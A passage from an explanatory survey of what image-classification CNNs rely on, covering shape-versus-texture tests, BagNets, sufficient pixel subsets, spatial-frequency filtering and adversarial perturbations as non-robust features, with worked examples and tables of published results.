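where n_s and n_t are the numbers of answers that match the shape and the texture. It was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet50 and 17.2% for VGG-16, another CNN. The cat with elephant skin was still a cat to people but usually an elephant to the networks.

The shape-bias score leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. A network that chooses the shape 100 times, the texture 300 times and something else 800 times has a shape bias of 25%, even though two thirds of its answers aren't counted. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

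CNNs' preference for texture depends on their training images. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81%. It handled noise and several other distortions better than the standard network, but JPEG compression worse, with an error score of 89.3 against 76.8. Part of this difference reflects its lower accuracy on ordinary photographs (60.2%, against 76.1%). Training on both the original and the repainted images lowered the JPEG error score to 69.7, so a preference for shape alone does not determine how sensitive a network is to compression.

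### Networks limited to small patches

A network can classify ImageNet images without recognising whole shapes. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a CNN, called a BagNet, that cannot recognise them. They replaced many of the 3×3 filters in a ResNet50 with 1×1 filters, which keeps the receptive fields small. A BagNet computes class scores for each small patch separately and averages them over the image, so the positions of the patches do not affect the result.

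Suppose a photograph of a bicycle has four informative patches, whose "bicycle" scores are 6 for each wheel, 3 for the frame and 1 for the saddle. The photograph's score is their average, 4. A picture of four loose wheels would score 6, so the BagNet would rate it higher for "bicycle" than the photograph of a real one.

With patches of 33×33 pixels, about 2% of the image, the BagNet's top five guesses included the correct label for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With 17×17 patches the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's. Geirhos and colleagues report 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet50 and 70.0% for a BagNet with 9×9 patches. When they trained and tested both networks on the repainted images, ResNet50 still reached 79.0% but the BagNet only 10.0%, so the repainting had evidently removed most of the information in small patches that identifies the object.

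A BagNet's patch scores also show which cues it uses. For the tench, a large fish, the strongest evidence was often fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers often pose for photos holding their catch. The fingers are a shortcut, like the grass behind a cow, and would be missing from a photo of a tench in a pond. The BagNets did not always rely on backgrounds, and largely ignored the forest behind a deer.

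BagNets' high accuracy shows that small patches are enough to classify most ImageNet images, but ordinary CNNs may not use them the same way. To test whether they do, Brendel and Bethge masked separate parts of an image one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, if removing a wheel lowers the score by 2 and removing the frame lowers it by 1, removing both lowers it by 3. If a network needs the wheel and the frame together, its score might fall by 3 when either is removed and still by only 3 when both are. VGG-16 behaved much like a BagNet for parts more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks combined distant parts more.

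They also scrambled photographs into textures that keep the local patterns but lose the overall arrangement. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found the scrambled images much harder. This result is weaker than it looks, because the scrambling method preserves the sums G_ab used in style transfer, which are computed from the feature maps of a VGG-type network. The method doesn't work with ResNets, and researchers don't fully understand why.

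### Objections to the cue-conflict test

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to how the cue-conflict images were made and shown:

- The textures contain more than texture. They also carry colour and pieces of shape, such as parts of a chair.
- The texture covers the background as well as the object, so it fills more of the image than the shape does. A CNN that adds up local evidence will favour it for that reason alone.
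- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape.

The first objection is hard to dispute. For objects without a typical surface, such as bottles, Geirhos and colleagues used pictures of many of the objects side by side as the texture, and those pictures contain the objects' shapes. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also finds that the images don't fully separate shape from texture.

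One of Geirhos and colleagues' own experiments gives some support to the second objection. When they filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white, the networks' preference for texture weakened. They considered these images harder to interpret because shape and texture are less clearly separated. The third objection remains open because people told to ignore shape and choose the texture still leaned towards shape, but used the same icons.

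A more basic problem is that a network can favor texture over shape when the two conflict without depending on texture to classify ordinary images. Suppose an object's shape adds 4 to the score of its class and its texture adds 5. The cat with elephant skin then scores 5 for "elephant" and 4 for "cat". The network classifies every such image by texture, so its shape bias is 0%. If a filter removes the texture from an ordinary cat photograph, "cat" still scores 4 and every other class scores 0, so the network loses no accuracy.

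### Accuracy after removing one cue

Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one cue at a time from 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 in each of 16 categories. To remove texture, they used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. This smooths a cat's fur but mostly keeps the cat's outline. To disrupt global shape, they cut each image into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6×6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, disrupted local shape as well. To remove colour, they converted the images to greyscale.

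Twenty people took the same test. They saw only one version of each image, for a fifth of a second, and chose from a list of category names instead of icons. The table shows relative accuracy.

| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
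| ConvNeXtV2, a recent CNN | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet, another CNN | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| CLIP, a transformer trained on captioned images | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The ordinary ResNet50 lost far more accuracy when the pieces were small than when the texture was smoothed. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs have no built-in texture bias and that ordinary ones rely mainly on local shape. Modern training, with longer schedules and more varied alterations of the training images, removed much of the difference between ResNet50 and people, but it did not do the same for EfficientNet.

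The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. A piece of a bottle counts as texture in the cue-conflict images and as local shape in the shuffling test. Both studies find that an ordinary ResNet50 depends on small-scale patterns much more than people do. The shuffling test also cannot rule out that a network works like a BagNet. When the pieces are 37 pixels wide, only about 2% of all possible 33×33 patches lie entirely within one piece, so shuffling would damage nearly all the patches that a BagNet with that patch size uses.

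### How much the suppression test can bear

Most of the photographs were ones that a ResNet50 had classified with the most confidence. Such images probably contain several cues that are each enough to classify them, so removing one looks harmless. On ImageNet as a whole, with all 1,000 classes, the average relative accuracy was 62% without texture and 24% without local shape. Texture therefore matters more than the 80% in the table suggests, but local shape mattered more than texture in 88% of the classes.

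Shuffling also creates new edges where the pieces meet. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues took the borders from a shuffled image and drew them over the original, which left everything else in place. With an 8×8 grid, the results were:

| | Grid lines only | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, basic training | 54% | 7% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 55% | 34% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 91% | 35% |

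Lines two pixels wide alone caused about half of the loss for the ordinary ResNet50 and about two thirds for the better-trained one. The lines also interrupt some contours, so not all of this loss is a reaction to the edges themselves. Burgert and colleagues rightly conclude that the lines don't explain the whole effect, but a large share of the loss attributed to missing shape could come from an artifact of the test.

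The two main removals also differ in strength. By the study's measures, the bilateral filter left 52% of the texture, while shuffling with a 6×6 grid left 18% of the shape. If accuracy fell in proportion to the amount removed, correcting for this difference would shrink the gap between the two accuracy losses from about 3.5-fold to about twofold. But accuracy may not fall proportionally, and the last traces of texture might matter most. The texture measures mainly track fine detail, so the test is similar to removing high spatial frequencies, which researchers can also do band by band.

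The scoring affects the comparison with people. An answer counted only if the network gave that category a probability above 0.5. When Burgert and colleagues took the most probable category instead, the score on images without local shape rose from 28% to 36% for the ordinary ResNet50 and from 65% to 75% for ConvNeXtV2, which is nearly the human score.

The study had only twenty participants, and only about four of them saw any one version of an image. That is enough to establish a difference as large as 76% against 28%, but not small differences between people and the best networks. Modern training may also help for a reason unrelated to shape, because it often involves pasting a rectangle from one photograph into another, so these networks had already been trained on images with abrupt seams.

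### Photographs, medical images and aerial views

A network's reliance on each cue also depends on the kind of picture. Burgert and colleagues ran the same tests on ResNet50s trained for 15 collections, five each of everyday photographs, medical images and aerial or satellite views. The collections have different numbers of classes, so they corrected for guessing:

relative accuracy = (A_altered − A_chance) / (A_original − A_chance).

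If guessing gives 10% and accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, the result is 40/80 = 0.5.

On everyday photographs, disrupting shape lowered the networks' performance most, while removing colour or texture had little effect. Removing colour lowered performance substantially on most of the medical collections, the exception being chest X-rays, which have no colour. Smoothing the texture clearly reduced performance on tissue slides and blood cells, but hardly at all on pictures of skin and retinas. Networks for aerial views relied most on texture, which makes sense because classes such as farmland and housing appear mostly as surface patterns.

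Some of the difference comes from pretraining. The main networks for photographs had first trained on ImageNet, while those for medical and aerial images started from random weights. When the aerial networks also started from ImageNet weights, their performance fell by up to 20% less when texture or colour was removed.

The tests don't show whether a cue is legitimate. Colour can reveal disease in a tissue sample, but it can also reveal which laboratory stained it, and converting the image to greyscale removes both signals. Separating legitimate cues from artifacts takes a more specific alteration, such as removing the organ and leaving only the background.

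### The smallest set of pixels that is enough

Instead of removing one cue, researchers can ask how little of an image a network needs. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for sufficient input subsets, which are small sets of pixels that keep the network's confidence above a threshold when everything else is masked with the average colour. The search has two stages:

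1. Mask the pixel whose removal lowers the confidence least, and repeat until no pixels are left.
2. Put pixels back in reverse order until the confidence reaches the threshold.

For example, an image might have four pixels that add 5, 3, 1 and −2 to the score for "ship", with a threshold of 4. The full image scores 7. The search first removes the pixel worth −2, which raises the score to 9, then those worth 1, 3 and 5. Putting back the pixel worth 5 is enough to pass the threshold. Because the search removes evidence against the class first, the remaining pixels can make the network more confident than the whole image did.

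On CIFAR-10, the networks were on average slightly more confident when given only the best 5% of the pixels, about 51 of 1,024, than when given the whole image. A subset of pixels sufficient for 99% confidence made up less than 3% of the image on average and looked like a few scattered dots. Four people who saw 5% of the pixels named the right class 19% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

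ImageNet photographs have so many pixels that masking them one at a time would take about 4 billion runs of the network per image. Carter and colleagues therefore used the gradient to choose 100 pixels to mask at a time. On average, Inception v3, a later version of GoogLeNet, needed 9% of an image's pixels to classify it with 90% confidence.

They then trained new networks on only the chosen pixels, 5% of each CIFAR-10 image or 10% of each ImageNet image, and tested them on test images reduced in the same way. The table compares the new networks' accuracy with that of the original networks and with results for randomly chosen pixels.

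| | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Inception v3, ImageNet | ResNet50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, full images | 95.2% | 77.2% | 76.1% |
| Original network, chosen pixels | 94.8% | 73.9% | 45.1% |
| New network, chosen pixels | 95.0% | 71.4% | 65.7% |
| Original network, random pixels | 10.1% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| New network, random pixels | 51.3% | 64.5% | 55.7% |

Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a network finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to people. They argue that these pixels carry real statistical patterns, since networks trained on them also succeed on new images. Training on these pixels left accuracy practically unchanged on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 6 points for Inception v3 and 10 for ResNet50, a loss they describe as small.

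A tenth of the pixels in a 299×299 ImageNet photograph is about as many as in a 95×95 picture, and when they are spread evenly, they show the whole object coarsely. A network that classifies 64.5% of images correctly from a random tenth of their pixels may well be recognising objects. The test with people covered only CIFAR-10, so it doesn't show whether people can recognise objects in the ImageNet subsets.

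Another explanation for the CIFAR-10 result is that the choice of pixels may pass on the original network's answer, since the search uses that answer to decide which pixels to keep. If the search tended to keep pixels along the bottom for "ship" and near the top for "airplane", a new network could learn the class from the positions alone. This fits well with the results for ResNet20, a smaller network, which reached 92.5% on full images but 94.9% when trained and tested on the 5% of pixels that ResNet18 had chosen. It is hard to see how 51 pixels could be more informative than the whole image unless the selection carried information about ResNet18's answers. Randomly chosen pixels can't pass on an answer this way, so their 51% accuracy, still five times as good as guessing, is a fairer estimate of what so few pixels contain.

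How scattered the subsets look also depends on the search method. *Minimal Sufficient Views* (2024) searched for sufficient sets made of connected regions instead of single pixels. In photographs of cats, it found recognisable parts such as eyes and ears, with several separate sets in most images. A network can therefore respond both to meaningless dots and to a cat's ear. Pixels can be sufficient without being necessary, and *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) treats sufficiency and necessity as separate problems.

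The size of a subset is also not a dependable warning sign. Carter and colleagues found smaller subsets for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) compared several network designs and found the opposite.

### Why borders can predict the label

In ImageNet photographs, the subsets of pixels sufficient for Inception v3's classification often lay along the image borders, although the object is usually near the centre. For a pizza, the pixels followed the plate and the table. For a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky.

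Such pixels can predict the label even when there is no error in the network or the test. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of traffic-light and mailbox photographs, and sky appears along the upper border in 80% of the traffic-light photographs and 20% of the mailbox photographs. The rule "sky at the border means traffic light" is then right 80% of the time. Because this pattern holds across the collection, the rule will pass an in-distribution test.

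The border-pixel rule reflects where people stand when they photograph traffic lights. It misses every traffic light in a tunnel and labels any mailbox photographed from below as a traffic light. A model that recognised the object would change its answer when the traffic light was removed and keep it when the sky was removed. The border-pixel rule does neither, however well it predicts the label, so it is a shortcut rather than a case of overfitting.

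The location of the subsets varied with the search method, so it is less certain how much Inception v3 depends on borders. On CIFAR-10, the subsets for ResNet20 clustered along the bottom border only because of how the program broke ties between equally unimportant pixels. With random tie-breaking, they moved towards the centre. The faster gradient search used for ImageNet also produced subsets near the edges on CIFAR-10, where the original search mostly had not. As Carter and colleagues reply, every subset is sufficient whichever method found it, but this means only that the network can reach its answer from the border. Training a network on a fixed frame around every photograph would test more directly what information the borders contain.

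### Altered images are unfamiliar images

The training images contain nothing like a cat with elephant skin, a picture cut into shuffled squares, or dots on a grey background. A network may fail on such images because they lack the information it needs, or because it has never learned to handle them.

Removing random pixels shows how much accuracy a network can lose because the altered images are unfamiliar. With 90% of the pixels missing, the accuracy of the original ResNet50 fell from 76.1% to 0.3%. A new ResNet50 trained on such images got 55.7% right, so the remaining pixels were still useful, and at least 55 of the 76 lost points came from unfamiliarity.

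Retraining solves this problem, but it only shows what information the altered images contain. The new network may use that information differently from the original. The ResNet18s trained on 5% of the pixels classified only 21% of full CIFAR-10 images correctly, so they had learned something quite different from the original network.

Another option is to train the network on images with missing pixels. Carter and colleagues masked a random fifth of the pixels in each training image. ResNet18 lost one point of accuracy on ordinary images (tested with the same masking) and gained five points on distorted ones, and its sufficient subsets became larger. But this, too, produces a different network from the one being studied.

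Researchers can remove the same cue from a trained network's test images in different ways and see whether the results agree. Burgert and colleagues repeated their tests on the 15 collections, rotating pieces of the images instead of shuffling them, using ordinary blur instead of the bilateral filter, and swapping colour channels instead of turning the images grey. The pattern stayed the same for nearly all collections, which makes it less likely that the side effects of one filter produced it. The check is weaker for shape, because rotated pieces leave the same kind of seams as shuffled ones.

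## Spatial frequencies and adversarial perturbations as unnoticed cues

CNNs may also rely on patterns that people don't notice. To find such patterns, researchers remove some spatial frequencies from an image or compute small changes to it that alter a network's answer.

### Splitting an image into waves

Any image is a sum of waves. Take a row of four pixels, (8, 4, 4, 0). It is the sum of a flat pattern, two slow waves and a fast one:

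```
flat                 4   4   4   4
slow wave            2   0  -2   0
slow wave, shifted   0   2   0  -2
fast wave            2  -2   2  -2
----------------------------------
row                  8   4   4   0
```

A low-pass filter removes the fast wave and leaves (6, 6, 2, 2), while a high-pass filter keeps only the fast wave, (2, −2, 2, −2). The two results add up to the original row, so splitting the image this way loses no information.

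A calculation called the Fourier transform finds the strengths of the waves in any image. In two dimensions, each wave has a frequency u across and a frequency v down. A low-pass filter usually keeps the waves with

√(u² + v²) ≤ r

and sets the others to zero, and the reverse transform turns the result back into pixels. A 32×32 image has 1,024 such strengths, and a radius of r = 11 keeps 377 of them. Photographs contain far more slow variation than fast, so the high-frequency part looks almost uniformly grey until software stretches its contrast.

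### Fine detail that people overlook

Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, made two altered copies of CIFAR-10. One kept only the low frequencies, with r = 11. The other dropped about a tenth of the waves at random, the same ones from every image. The objects remained easy to recognise in both. They trained a 200-layer ResNet on each version and tested it on all three, with these error rates:

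| Training images | Ordinary test images | Low frequencies only | Random waves dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Low frequencies only | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Random waves dropped | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three versions | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

The ordinary network made more than four times as many errors when the fine detail was missing. Yet a network that had never seen fine detail did almost as well on ordinary photographs. The low frequencies contained nearly everything the task required, but the ordinary network had learned to depend on the higher ones too. A 92-layer network behaved similarly. On photographs of house numbers, the gaps between test sets were smaller, at most 8 points.

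Jo and Bengio conclude that CNNs tend to learn surface regularities rather than abstract concepts. Their results are better evidence that CNNs learn surface regularities than that they fail to learn abstract concepts, because the ordinary network still classified 77% of the low-frequency images correctly. Removing all frequencies above a fixed cutoff also leaves ripples around sharp edges, which were absent from the network's training images. Training on all three versions of the images reduced the gap to about 2 points. Jo and Bengio doubt that this taught the network anything about objects, but they did not test that.

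*High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) shows eight CIFAR-10 images that a ResNet18 classified correctly from their high-frequency parts alone, which people can barely see. The network misclassified the low-frequency parts of the same images, although these parts look almost like the originals. The examples were selected, so they prove that such cases exist but not that they are common.

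A less quoted result in the same work supports the opposite conclusion. Networks trained only on the low-frequency parts classified 62% to 77% of ordinary test images correctly, depending on the radius. Networks trained only on the high-frequency parts learned at least 94% of their training images but classified only 9% to 20% of the test images correctly, where guessing gives 10%.

Fine detail can still predict the label well if the test images are filtered too. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained and tested networks on heavily filtered ImageNet photographs. Accuracy reached 50% with only high frequencies, which left the images looking almost blank, and was above 30% with only the lowest frequencies, which left blobs of colour. Guessing among a thousand classes would give 0.1%. Like other tests that train new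 networks on altered images, this shows only what information each band holds.

Yin and colleagues added a single wave to every test image and recorded the error rate, then repeated this for each wave. A normally trained network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. On ImageNet, some waves reduced accuracy to below 30% when their strength averaged about 7% of the brightness range across a photograph 224 pixels wide. People could still recognise the objects when the waves were about 50% stronger.

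As in the earlier example of the unit with two waves, a network can be highly sensitive to a wave without normally using it, because ordinary photographs may contain hardly any of it. Jo and Bengio's first row is better evidence of reliance, because it came from removing detail that the photographs contained.

The frequencies a network is most sensitive to also depend on its dataset, training method and architecture. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found this in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* by splitting the gradient with respect to the pixels into spatial frequencies. Networks were consistently more sensitive to some frequencies than others, but CNNs do not all rely on the same band.

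### Frequencies that identify a class

The frequency band a network prefers may depend on the data. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, tested this with four datasets of artificial images, each with four classes. They divided the frequencies into four bands. In each dataset, one class contained waves from a single band, while the other classes mixed several bands. A ResNet18 always learned the single-band class first, even when its band was the highest. Other studies had found that networks learn low frequencies first when predicting a continuous quantity, but in these classification tasks the network learned the most distinctive band first.

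For photographs, they compared the average spectrum of each class with those of the others. Let E_i(u, v) be the average strength of wave (u, v) in class i. The score for that class and wave is

Σ_j sign(E_i(u, v) − E_j(u, v)),

where j runs over all other classes and the sign is 1 or −1. In a set of ten classes, a wave that is stronger in zebras than in eight other classes and weaker than in one scores 7. In a ten-class subset of ImageNet, zebras had unusually strong middle and high frequencies, while hummingbirds had unusually weak waves across almost the whole spectrum. A ResNet18 picked up both classes early in training.

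They then searched for frequency shortcuts, small sets of waves that a network uses to recognise one class. The search has three steps:

1. Remove one wave at a time from all images of a class and measure how much the network's loss rises.
2. Keep the 5% of waves whose removal raises the loss most.
3. Filter the whole test set so that only those waves remain, and see what the network answers.

If the network still recognises ships when images contain only the waves the search kept for "container ship", those waves are enough for recognition. If it also labels many filtered images of cats and zebras as ships, it is responding to the waves rather than to anything specific to ships. Both signs appeared for container ships and Siamese cats. The second sign is somewhat less conclusive than the first, because a network might also have a default answer for images that have lost 95% of their waves.

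Some of these shortcuts corresponded to shapes rather than fine texture, and included low frequencies. Using larger networks or varying the training images in common ways did not fully prevent them. A test set from another source may not reveal them, because it can contain the same shortcuts and make the network seem to generalise better than it does.

### When the shortcut is smooth shading

Much of this research used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, whose photographs mostly show single objects with a typical shape. In fabric samples or tissue slides, the classes differ mainly in fine, repeated patterns, which correspond to high frequencies. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) found in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* that networks trained on such images still relied heavily on the lowest frequencies, and classified better when they could not use them.

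They used eight collections:

- slides of bowel tissue (77,000 images in 14 classes)
- fabrics (350,000 images in 27 classes)
- ground surfaces such as grass and leaves (30,000 images in 40 classes)
- real and AI-generated pictures (35,000 images in 2 classes)
- galaxies (10,000 images in 4 classes)
- satellite views (27,000 images in 10 classes)
- CIFAR-10, as a standard for comparison
- NICO++, with 89,000 photographs of 60 kinds of everyday object in settings such as grass, water and dim light.

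They split each image into wave patterns with the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG also uses, but applied it to the whole image instead of 8×8 blocks. The strengths of these waves form a grid, with the lowest frequencies in the top left corner and the highest in the bottom right. They removed frequencies one diagonal at a time from both the training and test images, and trained a new network from scratch at each stage. Removing high or middle frequencies made little difference, but removing low frequencies improved in-distribution accuracy by up to 10% on the tissue, fabric, ground and AI-image collections.

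For the ground surfaces, nearly all of the gain came from removing the first diagonal, which holds only the average level of each colour channel. This raised a ResNet50's average accuracy across six training settings from 69.0% to 76.0%, and removing further diagonals added less than one percentage point. The network evidently did better when it couldn't use the picture's overall brightness and colour, which may depend on the weather or the camera as much as on the ground.

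To see what the original networks used, Şirin and colleagues left the training images intact and removed one diagonal at a time from the test images. A few low frequencies caused most of the accuracy loss in the texture collections. The lowest accounted for 28% on ground surfaces and 24% on tissue. Shrinking the images from 224 pixels to 56 raised these figures to 47% and 35%. Smaller images have fewer fine details to learn from, so the common practice of shrinking them can make the problem worse.

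Şirin and colleagues describe the low frequencies as background features, such as shading and camera effects. This fits the ground-surface result, but they did not trace each wave to its cause. Some of the low-frequency information could be genuine, such as the typical colour of a fabric. Their evidence that the low frequencies were a poor guide is that accuracy rose without them.

They call the effect a shortcut, but it appears in-distribution, which makes it partly overfitting under Geirhos and colleagues' classification. The network could have performed better by giving the low frequencies less weight, but it did not learn to do so in training.

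The tests on changed images are stronger evidence of shortcuts. Artificial fog, which mainly alters low frequencies, reduced accuracy on the texture collections by up to 70%. Removing the low frequencies improved accuracy in fog by up to 40%. This gain may have come from the networks having learned from finer patterns, but the filter also ran after the fog was added, so it removed much of the fog itself. Results were mixed for blur, which removes high frequencies. Removing low frequencies helped on some collections but hurt on others, because the networks then depended on detail that the blur destroyed.

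Şirin and colleagues tested networks on NICO++, a dataset of photographs without artificial fog. The networks were trained on photographs from four settings and then had to classify the same kinds of object in a fifth. Removing the low frequencies improved accuracy in all nine combinations of settings they tried, by up to 8%. In another test, networks learned to detect pictures made by one image generator, Midjourney, and then had to detect those made by another, Glide. Removing low frequencies raised accuracy by up to 25%.

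On CIFAR-10, the in-distribution gain was only 0.6%, hardly more than the variation between runs (0.3%), so experiments on this dataset alone would have missed the effect. The network used a wider range of frequencies there, and removing the lowest ones made little difference at first.

The other collections also had exceptions. On galaxy and satellite images, filtering lowered in-distribution accuracy by about 1% but raised accuracy under corruption by 3% to 7%. Two small transformers did not improve on fabrics. Pretraining on large collections sometimes helped. Hibou-L, a large model trained on tissue images, kept its accuracy of 90% when the lowest frequencies were removed. A ResNet50 less than a tenth of its size, trained from scratch on filtered slides, reached 88%. CLIP lost accuracy sharply, so filtering is not safe for every model.

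An artifact can therefore have any spatial frequency. The JPEG grid and sensor grain are fine patterns, but uneven lighting and a colour cast vary slowly or not at all across an image, so they remain when it is blurred.

### Features that a small change can reverse

Unlike a frequency filter, which removes a band the researcher has chosen, an adversarial perturbation changes a pattern determined by the network's own gradient. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that such perturbations often exploit patterns that genuinely predict the label. Many researchers had previously regarded them as an oddity of high-dimensional geometry or of limited training data.

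Their definitions use two classes, with the label y equal to 1 or −1. A feature f assigns a number to each image x, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over images from the distribution. Suppose f is 1 or −1 and matches the label in 90% of images. Then E[y · f(x)] = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

Now let an adversary add a perturbation δ from an allowed set Δ(x), for example all changes below a certain size. The feature is γ-robustly useful if

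E[min over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ,

for some γ above zero. In other words, it must still predict the label on average after the adversary has done the worst possible damage to each image. A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0.

The coarse and fine waves from the earlier example show why an adversary can easily reverse a faint pattern. Suppose the coarse wave has a strength of 50 in one class and −50 in the other, and the fine wave has a strength of 1 or −1, each with exceptions in 10% of images. Dividing the strengths by 50 and 1 respectively gives two features that are both 0.8-useful. If the adversary can change either strength by 2, the coarse feature shifts by 2/50 = 0.04 and its average drops to 0.76. The fine feature shifts by 2 and its average drops to −1.2, so it points to the wrong class.

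Ordinary training has no reason to prefer the coarse wave, because the two features predict the label equally well on unperturbed images.

Whether a feature is robust depends on how easily someone can reverse the pattern, not on where the pattern came from, so a non-robust feature isn't necessarily an artifact. Fine fur could be a non-robust feature of cats, though it is part of the cat. A large watermark has nothing to do with the animal but could be robust, because a small perturbation can't hide it.

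### Training on images with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues then tested whether adversarial perturbations contain useful features. They built a training set in which every label looks wrong:

1. They trained a standard network on ordinary images.
2. For each training image, they chose a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule. Under such a rule, every dog might get the target "cat".
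3. They computed a small perturbation that made the network classify the image as the target.
4. They saved the perturbed image with the target as its label.
5. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

To a person, the new training set contains pictures of dogs labelled "cat". If perturbations were meaningless quirks of the first network, the second network should have learned nothing of use from them. Its accuracy on ordinary test images was well above guessing:

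| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, targets by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The bottom row is the harder test because, with a fixed rule, the visible object also predicts the new label, so a dog's shape always goes with "cat". A network that learned only the shape would label every ordinary dog a cat and get all test images wrong. The network scored 43.7%, so the faint cat patterns must have outweighed the dog's shape in many cases. With random targets, the shape doesn't predict the label, so it is less likely to mislead the network.

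This experiment is more convincing than Carter and colleagues' experiment with selected pixels because the test images are unaltered photographs. The second network can classify them only if the patterns it learned from the perturbations also occur in ordinary pictures of the right classes.

The result proves that standard datasets contain non-robust features that help classify new images, and that adversarial perturbations can contain these features. It does not show how much of an ordinary network's accuracy comes from them, because the network that reached 63.3% had little else to learn from. It also does not show whether the patterns come from fur and feathers or from cameras and compression, since either would produce the same results.

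A companion experiment removed non-robust features instead. Ilyas and colleagues took a network trained to resist adversarial perturbations and recorded its last-layer responses to each training image. They then changed the pixels of an unrelated image until it produced nearly the same responses. A new network, trained in the ordinary way on these rebuilt images, had good accuracy on both normal and perturbed test images. When they rebuilt the images using a standard network's responses, the new network was accurate on normal images but had almost no resistance to perturbations. The vulnerability therefore comes partly from the data, not only from the training procedure. Choosing which features to keep, however, requires a network that is already resistant.

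The feature explanation also fits the finding that perturbations computed for one network often fool another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on images perturbed using a ResNet50, with target classes chosen by a fixed rule. The types that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by the ResNet50's perturbations. This is consistent with networks being vulnerable to the same changes because they have learned the same faint patterns, though five types are a small sample.

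### Perturbations without useful features

In one of several replies published in the journal *Distill* in 2019, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial perturbations that did not transfer to other networks. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could train a good classifier on those perturbations, so some adversarial perturbations are bugs. Ilyas and colleagues answer that they claimed only that useful non-robust features exist and cause vulnerability, not that these features are its only cause.

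Gabriel Goh pointed out that a perturbation towards "cat" may also add a little of a robust cat feature, such as a faint outline, and that the second network could have learned from this leakage. Goh measured the effect for random targets and found that it could account for a small amount of accuracy. Leakage matters even less with fixed targets, where the robust features mostly point to the wrong class.

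Goh also notes that a feature can meet the definition of useful and non-robust by being the sum of a robust, useful part and a fragile, useless one. Suppose a feature adds a score for the shape of a cat to a score for a faint pattern that occurs equally often in all animals. The sum predicts "cat" because of the shape, but an adversary can reverse it by changing the faint pattern, which doesn't help to tell animals apart. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition allows this, but point out that such features can't explain their results, because a network trained on perturbations made of useless patterns would not classify ordinary photographs correctly.

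*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) returns to the distinction between perturbations that use non-robust features and those that do not. It calls the second kind "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of a particular set of weights rather than patterns in the data.

Superposition is one way such blind spots could arise. In the earlier example with wheels, fur and sky, the wheel detector outputs 1 for a wheel. Adding fur and sky, both at half strength, lowers the output by 0.25 each, to 0.5, although the wheel has not changed. The drop depends on which features share units in this network, so another network that stores them differently might not react at all.

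Both kinds of perturbation evidently exist, so a successful attack on a network does not by itself show that it relies on a real pattern in the images. Training a second network on the perturbations is a better test. But the networks in these experiments all learned from labelled images in the usual way, and the patterns might be of little use to a network with a different training objective.

### Perturbations are not only fine detail

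Because adversarial perturbations often look like grain, several researchers proposed defending networks with JPEG compression, which discards fine detail. Yin and colleagues show why this defense is unreliable. They computed perturbations for a normally trained network on CIFAR-10 and found them spread fairly evenly over all spatial frequencies. The perturbations have a larger share of high frequencies than photographs do, but they also contain plenty of coarse variation, which remains when fine detail is removed.

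The network was also sensitive to added waves at nearly every frequency, so an adversary who can't use fine detail can search for a coarser pattern. The perturbations that still worked on a network trained to resist them were mostly coarse and had a spectrum similar to that of photographs. How an adversarial perturbation looks depends on the network and the method used to compute it, so its appearance is a poor guide to everything the network uses.

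### Adversarial training and its cost

The most direct way to discourage non-robust features is adversarial training. Ordinary training reduces the average loss L(x, y) on the training images. Adversarial training reduces

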